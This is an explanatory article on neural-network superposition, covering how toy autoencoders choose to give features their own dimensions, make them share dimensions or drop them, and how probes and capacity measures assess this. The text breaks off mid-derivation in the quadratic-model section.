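# Which features a neural network represents when its data contain far more features than it has neurons

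## What does it mean for a network to represent or drop a feature?

A neural network passes its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and the length of that list is the layer's width. In interpretability, the study of what these numbers encode, a feature is any property of the input that a network could encode, such as whether a text is in French or a photograph contains a dog. Realistic data have far more features than a layer has numbers, so the network cannot keep a separate number for each. Training determines which features the layer encodes and which it leaves out.

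The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a layer of width 10,000 in an environment with 10 million features. The layer might represent 10 of those features, or it might represent 1 million and still leave out nine in ten. If it represents 10, a linear transformation (multiplication by a fixed matrix) can align each represented feature with its own axis, where a researcher can read it off as a single number. If it represents 1 million, no such transformation exists, because a 10,000-dimensional space has only 10,000 axes. The width and the data are the same in both cases, so neither alone determines how many features the layer represents.

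### Neurons and directions

Each position in a layer's list of numbers is a neuron. The simplest code would give every represented feature its own neuron, whose value is large when the feature is present and near zero otherwise. Some neurons behave like this, but most seem not to. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model, and according to figures in the forum post, only 5,203 of them captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's activity. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

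A more general code gives each feature a direction in the space of activations, that is, a vector with one entry per neuron. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks use this code. In the formal version of Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, the activation vector h(x) for an input x is approximately a sum,

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρₙ(x)wₙ,

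where ρᵢ(x) is the value of feature i on that input and wᵢ is its feature direction. For a French text about a dog, the layer's activations would contain the "French" vector plus the "dog" vector. The features themselves may be very complicated functions of the text; only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. Strictly, the word neuron fits only those layers where something, usually a nonlinear function applied to each number separately, makes the individual axes special. Elsewhere "dimension" is the better word, and the width, written m from here on, counts either.

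How far the hypothesis holds is an open question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak one, in which they describe only some. It finds support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including features spread over several interacting subspaces. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) instead distinguishes adding features together linearly from being able to read them back out linearly. A layer may do the first without allowing the second. Linear readout is the more demanding property, and much of the difficulty in testing for features comes from assuming it.

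The field also doesn't agree on what a feature is. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the standard reference on the subject, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the last in mind, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. The choice of definition affects how many features there are. A library catalogue, for example, could have one feature for a book's language, with many possible values, or a separate yes-or-no feature for each language. Theories of feature selection mostly assume yes-or-no features, which results in very many features, with few active at once. The figure of 10 million in the forum post's example is an illustration, not a measurement.

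Given a fixed list of features, a layer can treat each one in three ways. It can give the feature a dedicated dimension, meaning a direction at right angles to those of all other represented features. It can make the feature share dimensions, with a direction that overlaps others. Or it can drop the feature, so that no direction encodes it. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This is geometrically possible because, although a space with m dimensions holds at most m directions at exact right angles, the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. The overlap causes interference, because when one feature is active, a readout along any overlapping direction picks up a little of it.

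### A network with a known list of features

Nobody can directly count the features that a trained language model drops, because nobody has a full list of the features in its data. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a list of directions from a layer's activations, give only an estimate of the features the layer kept. Elhage and colleagues therefore used synthetic data, in which every feature is known. Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is a feature. A feature is zero on most inputs, but with firing probability p it is active and takes a random value between 0 and 1. The sum of all the features' firing probabilities is the mean number of features active on an input, written Ē. The data are sparse when Ē is far smaller than n.

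The network that receives these data, the toy autoencoder, has to squeeze the n features through a layer of width m, smaller than n, and then rebuild them:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and its i-th column is wᵢ, the direction of feature i. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out, so there is never any doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. The bias b adds one adjustable constant per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. That last step matters a great deal. Without it, the best the network can do is keep the m most important features and lose the rest. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

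L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

in which Iᵢ, the importance of feature i, is the weight on errors in that feature. Importance stands in for usefulness: a network that has to tell dog breeds apart gains more from detecting floppy ears than from most other things it might detect.

Writing out a single output shows where the fates come from. As Prieto and colleagues set it out, the reconstruction of feature i is

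yᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ(wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ).

The first term is the signal, scaled by the squared length of the feature's direction. The sum is the interference, to which each other active feature contributes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and this feature's. The interference is zero for a feature with a dedicated dimension. If the network drops a feature, that feature's signal is zero and its output is a constant.

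With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, all three fates appear. Elhage and colleagues found that when the features are active all the time, the two most important get a dimension each and training drops the other three. When each feature is active on a fifth of inputs, the top four form two pairs, the members of a pair pointing in opposite directions, and training drops only the fifth. When each is active on a tenth of inputs, all five directions fit, spread out as a regular pentagon. Nothing changed between these runs except how often the features occur. (Why rarity should favour sharing is a matter of calculation, and the next section does it.)

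*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) changes this setup by giving every feature equal importance and letting active values range from 0 to 2. It also works at a much larger scale, for instance with 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average (p = 0.005).

The toy autoencoder's features are known because it receives them ready-made, and it only has to copy them. A language model has to compute features from raw text and then use them to predict the next word. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

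### Two tests of representation

In the toy autoencoder, the quickest way to tell whether the network represents feature i is to check the length of wᵢ. If the length is near 1, the network returns the feature at about its original size, and if it is near 0, the network has dropped the feature. To tell whether the feature has a dimension to itself or shares one, Elhage and colleagues also scale wᵢ to unit length, take its dot product with each of the other features' directions, and add up the squares. The sum is zero if the feature has its dimension to itself, and 1 or more if some group of other features can affect its readout as strongly as the feature itself does.

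The cut between long and short could have been arbitrary, but in trained networks it often is not. In the runs of Guo and colleagues with 10,000 statistically identical features, the lengths at small widths split into two clean groups, one with lengths of order 1 and one with lengths near zero. This allows a simple count of represented features,

r = (Σᵢ‖wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ‖wᵢ‖⁴,

which equals 300 if 300 directions have the same length and all others vanish. When some features fire more often than others, the represented ones have unequal lengths, and r becomes an effective number instead of a head count.

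Length says how strongly a feature enters the layer. Whether anything can get it out again is a separate question, which the second test addresses. A decoder is any rule that takes the activations and estimates a feature's value; R² is the share of the feature's variance that the decoder recovers:

R²ᵢ = 1 − (mean squared error on feature i) / (variance of feature i).

A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always guesses the feature's average scores 0. A dropped feature in the toy autoencoder also scores 0 once its bias has settled at the average, because the squared error then equals the variance. Prieto and colleagues include this test in their definition of superposition, which requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder recover every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance.

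The two tests can disagree. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a one-dimensional layer holds two independent features, each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The features point in opposite directions, so h = x₁ − x₂, and both directions have length 1 whatever the data. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both features are 1, because they cancel and h is 0. Its R² for each feature is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.99 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.5 the R² is zero, so this decoder does no better than guessing the average, even though both directions still pass the length test.

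R² is therefore the better of the two tests, at least where a researcher can compute it, but its value always depends on the decoder used. Shi and colleagues point out that a layer's width limits what it can represent only if numerical precision is also limited, because a single number with unlimited decimal places could carry the values of any number of features in its digits. If every conceivable decoder counts, almost no layer ever drops a feature. The claim that a layer represents a feature is therefore meaningful only once we specify what kind of decoder must be able to read it.

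### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

In a real network the feature directions are unknown, and neurons that respond to several features are not enough to establish superposition. A layer that represents more features than it has neurons must have some neurons like this, but a layer that represents no more features than neurons can have them too, if its feature directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes.

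If two neurons each represent one of two features, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The first neuron's activation becomes (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and the second's becomes (x₁ + x₂)/√2, so anyone inspecting the neurons one by one would call them polysemantic. But the two directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating back restores the original code exactly. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that superposition should be defined by the overlap between feature directions, which a rotation leaves unchanged, rather than by the behaviour of neurons, which depends on the choice of axes.

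Training has a reason to line features up with neurons, since the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but the forum post lists several ways this alignment can fail even when a network has more neurons than features. Random initialization may place two features on one neuron by chance. Two strongly correlated features may end up as a single weighted mixture. Some tasks also call for mixtures. For example, a network can compute the product of two inputs from the difference between the square of their sum and the square of their difference, so its neurons respond to both inputs even though the problem has only two dimensions. The post's author still suspects that superposition causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity in real networks, and acknowledges having no concrete demonstration of these other causes in a real model. Barez and colleagues likewise treat superposition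 in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact.

### Failed probes

To test whether a real network represents a named feature, researchers usually train a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression that predicts the feature from a layer's activations. Because a probe is a decoder, a good score shows that the activations contain information about the feature, but a bad score is much harder to interpret.

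The probe may be too weak. In the one-dimensional example above, the best linear probe for either feature reaches an R² of exactly 1/2, however rare the features are, because half of the variance in h always comes from the other feature. On the same activations, the decoder that separates positive from negative values approaches an R² of 1 as the features become rarer. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a probe's performance gives a lower bound on the information that a representation holds about a property, and that a poor probe gives a loose bound. The paper therefore recommends using the best-performing probe available, and rejects the worry that a flexible probe might merely learn the task by itself. This advice is reasonable for measuring information, but less helpful for finding out what the next layer can easily use, which is what the linear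 hypothesis is about.

A linear probe can also fail because it is trained to detect the wrong property. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Linear probes for the state of each square did poorly, while nonlinear ones did much better, which suggested that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network for a different property in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. A linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty was right about 75% of the time, against 61.8% for always guessing the likeliest state. A linear probe that classified them as belonging to the player about to move, belonging to the opponent or empty was right 99.6% of the time, above the best nonlinear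 probe for colours (98.7%). The player to move changes every turn, so a direction for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, and no fixed direction matches "black" throughout the game. Adding the new directions to the activations also changed the network's predicted moves in line with the altered board, so the network was using them.

Finally, a probe may score low because the input holds too little information. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score between a floor, the score that a declared set of simple inputs allows, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. Comparing a score with the floor helps prevent false positives. When the floor is what the text alone gives, some well-known claims that language models represent geography, truth or the demographics of their users hold up, and others largely fail. False negatives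 are less likely when the score is also compared with the ceiling. Garg trained small networks to pool the results of several scientific studies and probed them for a quantity they need to weight the studies correctly. On data unlike the training data, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data carried less information about the quantity. The probe's share of the gap between floor and ceiling rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, so the lower R² does not show that the networks were losing the feature.

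## When does sharing a dimension beat dropping a feature?

Once every dimension of a layer is taken, any further feature adds to the loss. Dropping the feature makes the output wrong whenever the feature is active, while having it share a dimension makes the output wrong when interference corrupts a readout. Sharing can lower the loss only if the network has a nonlinear step after the layer. Even then, which error is smaller depends on how often the features are active.

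### The linear network

Removing the ReLU from the toy autoencoder leaves a linear network, y = WᵀWx + b. Guo and colleagues cite a 1989 result by Baldi and Hornik that the best linear network performs a principal-component projection, which keeps the m perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest. If the features are independent and vary equally, this amounts to keeping the m most important ones.

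A formula that Elhage and colleagues adapted from earlier work on linear networks shows why overlap doesn't help. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The first sum falls as more features reach full length, and the second, the interference, rises as their directions overlap. With two equally important features and one dimension, W is a pair of numbers [a, b], and the two sums add up to 1 + (1 − a² − b²)². This total is never less than 1, the value when the network drops one feature outright (a = 1, b = 0). Sharing the dimension can't lower it further, because whatever the network gains by lengthening one direction it loses on the other. The opposed code from the previous section, W = [1, −1], gives a total of 2.

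Making the features rarer changes nothing. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, calculated how far a linear network can reduce the loss below that of a network that always outputs zeros. For equally important features whose values average zero, the reduction is

p·μ₂·Σᵢ(2λᵢ − λᵢ²),

where μ₂ is the mean square of an active feature's value and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of WᵀW. At most m of these eigenvalues differ from zero, and each contributes at most 1, so the reduction is at most p·μ₂·m. The firing probability multiplies the whole expression. It scales the benefit of a feature and the harm from interference by the same amount, and so has no effect on which W is best. The linear networks that Elhage and colleagues trained agree with this: they kept the top m features at every level of sparsity.

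### Two features in one dimension

The ReLU breaks this tie between benefit and harm by setting negative readouts to zero. The smallest example, again from Shi and colleagues, has one dimension and two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network can store the first feature exactly and always output 0 for the second, or it can use the opposed code, which outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Only four inputs are possible, so it is easy to list every error.

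| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability | Squared error, storing only x₁ | Squared error, opposed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | p(1 − p) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | p(1 − p) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | p² | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | p | 2p² |

The opposed code fails only when both features are active. Its average error is 2p², compared with p for dropping a feature, so sharing gives a lower average error when p is below 1/2. At p = 0.1, sharing reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02, and at p = 0.01, from 0.01 to 0.0002. Rarity favours sharing because a dropped feature causes an error every time it is active, whereas a shared one causes an error only when its partner is also active, which is much less common when both features are rare.

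The value 1/2 depends on how the network handles the dropped feature. A network with a bias can output the feature's average, p, instead of 0, which lowers the error from dropping to p(1 − p) and the threshold to 1/3. If the opposed code also uses a bias, with its weights still at 1 and −1, the best bias is p²/(1 − p + p²), and the threshold moves back up to about 0.38. Shi and colleagues warn that the difference p − 2p² compares two particular procedures and is not the largest benefit that sharing could offer. The exact threshold is therefore not very important, but in every variant the error from dropping scales with p and the error from sharing scales with p².

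Unequal importance shifts the balance. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second a smaller importance I, and go back to an output of 0 for a dropped feature. Dropping the second feature costs I·p. Sharing costs (1 + I)p², since a coincidence spoils both readouts, including that of the more important feature. Sharing wins when

p < I/(1 + I).

For I = 0.1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. If both features fire on 5% of inputs, the loss is 0.00275 from sharing and 0.005 from dropping the second feature. If they fire on 20%, the loss is 0.044 from sharing and only 0.02 from dropping, so it is better to drop the second feature than to let it interfere with the first. When I is greater than 1, the first feature becomes the one to drop, and the threshold is 1/(1 + I).

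In this example, whether sharing beats dropping depends on how often the stored feature is active. Suppose the stored feature fires with probability p₁ and the extra one with probability p₂. Dropping the extra feature adds I·p₂ to the expected loss, and sharing adds (1 + I)p₁p₂. Sharing gives the lower loss when p₁ is below I/(1 + I), whatever p₂ is. The extra feature's frequency cancels out because a rarer feature is worth less to store but also interferes less often, in exact proportion.

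In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, an active feature takes a value between 0 and 1, which favors sharing even more than when active features always equal 1. When both features are active, the opposed code outputs the difference between their values for the larger one and 0 for the smaller, so the error on each equals the smaller value. For equally important features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is p²/3. Dropping one feature and outputting its mean gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Sharing is therefore better when p is below 4/7, up from 1/3 when active features always equal 1. For an extra feature of importance 0.1, the threshold is 0.16.

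### The same accounting with many features

With n features there are far too many input patterns to list, but they can be grouped by how many features are active. Elhage and colleagues write the loss as

L = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + pⁿLₙ,

where Lₖ collects the losses on inputs with exactly k active features. As p approaches zero, the first two terms dominate. L₀ only penalizes positive biases, because on an empty input the correct output is zero everywhere. L₁ contains the choice of directions. For an active value of 1 it is

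L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)².

This is nearly the linear formula, except that the ReLU now acts inside the interference term. If two directions point away from each other, wᵢ·wⱼ is negative and the ReLU turns the interference into zero, so an input with one active feature produces no error on the other. A positive overlap still causes error unless a negative bias is large enough to cancel it. Opposed directions therefore let features share a dimension with the least loss, and any arrangement that needs positive overlaps adds to the loss even when the features are never active together.

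### The trained phase diagrams

So far we have compared codes written by hand. To see which codes training produces, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the firing probability, which was the same for both features, from 1 down to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. They mapped the results in what they call a phase diagram. They also drew a theoretical phase diagram by calculating which of three codes has the lowest loss: [1, 0], which drops the second feature; [0, 1], which drops the first; or [1, −1], which makes the two features share the dimension.

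Both diagrams have the same three regions. When the features are frequent, the network represents the more important one and drops the other. When they are rare enough, the two share the dimension, and the more unequal their importances, the rarer they must be to share it. The theoretical diagram changes abruptly between regions because each code's loss follows its own curve as p changes, and the best code switches where two curves cross. At that crossing, the length of the second feature's direction jumps from 0 to 1.

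The possible codes for three features in two dimensions include two kinds of sharing. The extra feature can form an opposed pair with one of the others, or it can have a dimension to itself while the other two form the pair. When features are 0 or 1, an opposed pair adds a loss of p² times the sum of its two importances, so pairing the two least important features gives the lowest loss. Importance therefore determines which features share a dimension as well as which are dropped. The diagrams from trained models again showed distinct regions for these strategies.

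The theoretical diagram for three features leaves out the triangle, in which three directions in a plane point 120 degrees apart and every overlap is −1/2. Shi and colleagues show that a ReLU decoder then recovers any single active feature exactly, although three equally active features cancel and look the same as an empty input. For equally important 0/1 features, each active with probability p, the triangle's average loss is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. If two features instead point in opposite directions along one dimension and the third has its own, the average loss is 2p², so the triangle is better whenever p is below 1/3. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams miss much of the structure, and they name the triangle as the best arrangement for three equal features.

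In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind identified another omission in the two-feature case. He solved the expected loss exactly for a network without biases, so he could search over all weights instead of three candidates. When both features are important and frequent, the best weights are both close to 1/√2. He called this the "confused feature" regime, because the layer stores only the sum of the two features and the network outputs half of that sum for each. The total squared error is (x₁ − x₂)²/2, and its average for two independent features with the same distribution is the variance of one of them. Dropping a feature and outputting its mean gives the same expected loss. The regime may therefore arise partly because the network has no biases, since averaging the two features is a way to use their mean without a bias.

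McGrath's solution also shows that not all the transitions are abrupt. Between some regions the best weights change smoothly with sparsity, which he thinks explains a blurry patch in the trained diagram where the three regions meet. The jump between the opposed code and the confused one does seem discontinuous. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reports in another comment that the diagrams replicate but look quite different with other activation functions. The three outcomes are more reliable than the position and sharpness of the boundaries between them.

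### Larger networks and their geometry

With more features, the regions appear one after another inside a single network. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were dense, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest, as a linear network would. As the features became sparser, the least important of the stored features began to share dimensions in opposed pairs, while the most important kept their own. At high sparsity, every feature shared a dimension. The results were essentially the same with 80 features and 20 dimensions, where each feature was 0.9 times as important as the one before.

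The two-feature formula explains this order. The fifth feature is the least important one a dense network would keep, and the sixth is the most important one it would drop. The sixth is 0.7 times as important as the fifth, so sharing a dimension beats dropping the sixth when p is below 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41. For the first and sixth features, the ratio is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, and sharing beats dropping only when p is below about 0.14. These figures assume 0/1 features and an output of 0 for dropped ones, so they won't match the trained networks exactly, but the order should be the same.

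If all features are equally important and equally frequent, importance no longer determines which features share, and the geometry becomes easier to see. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 such features and 30 dimensions and measured the number of dimensions per represented feature. As sparsity increased, this number did not fall steadily. It stayed near 1, then stayed near 1/2 over a wide range in which nearly all the features were in opposed pairs. A measure of each feature's individual share of a dimension showed more such plateaus, each corresponding to a regular shape whose corners are the feature directions:

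| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A network with 30 dimensions contains many of these small shapes, in subspaces at right angles to one another. Features in different shapes don't interfere, which limits how many features can disturb any one readout. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons spread out on a sphere when they repel each other. The resemblance arises because, if the biases are zero and all represented features have length 1, the interference term in L₁ acts as a repulsion between points on a sphere.

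In the pentagon, unlike in the opposed pairs, an active feature leaks into its neighbours even when nothing else is active. Each direction has an overlap of −0.81 with two others, which the ReLU removes, and +0.31 with its two neighbours, which it doesn't. For rare features with values between 0 and 1 and no biases, this leakage produces a total loss of about 0.318p. That is slightly less than the loss of about 0.333p from using two opposed pairs and dropping the fifth feature.

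Networks can widen that margin by adding negative biases and lengthening the directions to compensate, as Elhage and colleagues' networks did. If the features were always 0 or 1, a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45 would remove the leakage, giving an output of exactly 1 for an active feature and 0 for its neighbours. With graded values, the same bias distorts small values, so sharing a dimension still introduces some error.

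This leakage also limits the earlier result that a feature's own frequency cancels out. Elhage and colleagues took five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, and varied the frequency of one. When that feature was more frequent, the other directions moved away from it, and when it was rarer, they moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four as two opposed pairs. In an opposed pair, an extra feature does harm only when it is active. In a pentagon, including the fifth feature makes the other four leak into one another even when it is absent, so if it is rare enough, representing it adds more error than it removes.

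It is doubtful how much of this geometry carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of it seemed "too elegant to be true" and thought it was at least partly specific to their toy model. Two of them added in a later note that the shapes are cleaner when more features compete for the space and after longer training. The comparison between p and p² doesn't depend on these shapes.

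### Adding one feature to a full layer

Guo and colleagues use that comparison to rule out a whole class of solutions. They start with a layer that gives m features a dimension each and drops all the others, outputting the mean for each dropped feature. Then they add one more feature, pointing in the direction opposite to one already stored. If an active feature's value has mean v̄ and variance σ², representing the extra feature removes an error of

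p(v̄² + σ²) − p²v̄².

The new error arises only when the extra feature and its partner are both active, which happens with probability p² if they are independent. Sharing a dimension therefore removes error of order p and adds error of order p², so when features are rare it always lowers the loss, and keeping exactly m features is never optimal.

In Guo and colleagues' runs with p = 0.005, the gain from one extra feature is about 0.0066, roughly 200 times the harm from sharing a dimension, which is about 0.000033. Each of the m stored features can be paired with another that points in the opposite direction. The pairs are at right angles, so no pair adds to the interference in another. A layer with 2m features in pairs therefore does better than one with m features. Consistent with this argument, the effective number of represented features in the trained networks was greater than m at every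 width tested.

Opposed pairs let a layer represent at most 2m features, but a different kind of network can gain more from sharing. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and let the features take positive and negative values. Opposed directions are useless in this network because the cube preserves signs, so a feature's partner would always respond with the wrong sign. But the cube also shrinks small numbers much more than large ones, so an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001 while a full-length signal of 1 remains 1. The network can therefore use many directions with small overlaps instead of a few pairs with large ones.

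For power k and more than mᵏ features, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner proved that the largest possible reduction in loss lies between constant multiples of

min(p·mᵏ, m·p^(1/k)) and p·mᵏ.

Setting k = 1 gives p·m, the limit for a linear network. A network that uses only non-overlapping directions also stays at order p·m, whatever the power. Overlapping directions raise the reduction to order p·mᵏ. With m = 10 and k = 3, this is 1,000p rather than 10p, apart from constants that the proof doesn't specify. The two bounds agree only when p is below about 1/mᵏ, or one active feature in a thousand in this example. For more frequent features, the best reduction is still uncertain, and the numerical runs, with 6,000 features and 10 or 15 dimensions, don't settle it. The advantage appears in a network with no ReLU and no opposed pairs, so it doesn't depend on either. It needs sparse features and a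 nonlinear step that suppresses interference more than signal.

The argument of Guo and colleagues assumes that the features are independent, rare and never negative, and that each one affects the loss. If two features always fired together, an opposed pair would fail on every input where either was active, and the resulting loss would also be of order p. If values could be negative, the ReLU could not distinguish a negative value of one feature from a positive value of its partner. Equal importance simplifies the calculation, but an unimportant feature is still worth representing if its partner is rare enough, as in the two-feature case. The argument compares the losses of two codes but doesn't show that training will get from the worse one to the better one.

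Under these assumptions, a network should not keep only a few features. The forum post discussed in the previous section described a hypothetical layer of width 10,000 that represents only 10 of 10 million features. Such a layer would have 9,990 unused dimensions, and storing a feature in any of them would lower the loss without causing interference. Even with every dimension filled, the layer would have a higher loss than one that stored 20,000 features in opposed pairs. If a real layer of that width keeps only 10 features, at least one of the assumptions must be false. The simplest possibility is that the other features have no importance for the task. When I = 0, the threshold I/(1 + I) is zero, so such a feature is never worth storing at another's expense, however rare it is.

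## How is a fixed width divided among features of unequal importance?

We can compare p with p² to decide whether one extra feature should share a dimension, but not to decide how much of a dimension each feature should get when many features of different importance share a layer and giving one more room leaves less for the others. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats this as an allocation problem. The layer has m dimensions in total, each feature can take any fraction of a dimension up to one, and the best allocation gives the lowest loss.

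### Capacity and its upper limit

The fraction of a dimension that feature i takes up is its capacity,

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. If no other direction overlaps wᵢ, the sum contains only ‖wᵢ‖⁴ and the capacity is 1. Every overlap makes the denominator larger and the capacity smaller. In an opposed pair of equal length, each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and in a triangle, 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. A dropped feature has capacity 0 by convention, since the formula would give 0/0. As Shi and colleagues point out, this is the same quantity that Elhage and colleagues used to identify the regular shapes in their trained networks.

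The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than m. Scherlis and colleagues proved this, and Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a shorter proof. It uses the matrix F = WWᵀ, called the frame operator, and a second measure of a feature's share, the leverage score

ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ,

where F⁺ is the inverse of F, or its pseudo-inverse if F has no ordinary one. The denominator of Cᵢ is equal to wᵢᵀFwᵢ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

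‖wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ).

Dividing both sides by wᵢᵀFwᵢ shows that Cᵢ is at most ℓᵢ. The leverage scores add up to the rank of W, which is at most m because W has m rows.

When the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a feature's capacity is the squared correlation between its value and a linear readout along its direction, and its leverage score is the R² of its best linear decoder. Scherlis and colleagues suspected the second result but did not check it, but it follows from the standard regression formula. The bound therefore means that a linear decoder can recover at most m features' worth of variance from m numbers.

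The total can also be less than m. Two unit-length directions 60 degrees apart in a plane each have capacity 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, for a total of 1.6 out of a possible 2.

Shi and colleagues stress that capacity describes only the geometry of the directions. It doesn't determine the decoder, the decoder's accuracy, or whether later layers use the feature. A ReLU decoder recovers rare features almost perfectly from an opposed pair, so a capacity of 1/2 doesn't mean that half of the information about a feature is lost. Even a direction of length 0.01 can have a capacity of 1 if it is at right angles to all the others.

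### A common price

Scherlis and colleagues use capacity to derive a rule for selecting features. They write the loss as a function of the capacities alone, with W otherwise optimized. They assume that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss, and that some matrix W can achieve any division of capacity into shares between 0 and 1 that add up to m. Under these assumptions, the best division uses all m dimensions.

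The marginal benefit of a feature, −∂L/∂Cᵢ, is the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gains capacity. If two features have fractional shares but different marginal benefits, moving a little capacity from the one with the lower benefit to the one with the higher benefit reduces the loss. All features with fractional shares must therefore have the same marginal benefit at the best division. A feature with a full dimension may have a marginal benefit above this shared value, because it can't take any more capacity, and a dropped feature may have one below it, because it has no capacity left to remove. The shared value is the one at which the shares add up to m.

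Under this rule, features share capacity only if each additional unit of capacity is worth less than the one before. If returns increase instead, the feature that gains capacity benefits even more from the next transfer, and the transfers continue until one of the two features has a share of 0 or 1. Scherlis and colleagues say these limits explain why so many features in the toy autoencoder had either no capacity or a full dimension.

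### The quadratic model

Whether returns diminish depends on the network and the data. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network whose neurons square their inputs. The features xᵢ are independent, with the same distribution, mean zero and variance one, and the network has to compute a single number,

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + … + vₙxₙ².

The network's output is ‖Wx‖² + b, the sum of the m squared neuron inputs plus a constant. It therefore has to approximate n squaring operations with only m neurons, whereas the toy autoencoder has to compress and restore its input. The importance of feature i is vᵢ, its coefficient in the target. The error from dropping a feature scales with vᵢ², whereas in the toy autoencoder the importance Iᵢ multiplies the squared error directly.

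The relevant property of the data is kurtosis, written κ: the average fourth power of a feature's distance from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher when more of the variance comes from rare, large values. Sparsity raises it. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values average zero, its kurtosis is the kurtosis of the active values divided by p. For active values spread evenly over a symmetric interval, this gives

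κ = 9/(5p),

which is above 3 when p is below 0.6. For active values of +1 or −1, κ is 1/p, and p has to be below 1/3. A feature doesn't have to be sparse to have high kurtosis, however. One that follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, is almost never zero and has a kurtosis of 6.

Writing qᵢ for the squared length ‖wᵢ‖², and with b at its best value, the expected loss is

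L = (κ − 1)Σᵢ(qᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2Σᵢ≠ⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)².

The first sum is the error in the coefficients of the squares. The second comes from products such as x₁x₂, which are absent from the target but appear in the network's output whenever two directions overlap. Only the first sum grows with kurtosis, because the spurious products arise only when two features are active together, which happens with probability p² rather than the p for a single feature. The formula assumes that the features are independent, since correlated features would add further terms.

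Substituting the definition of capacity gives

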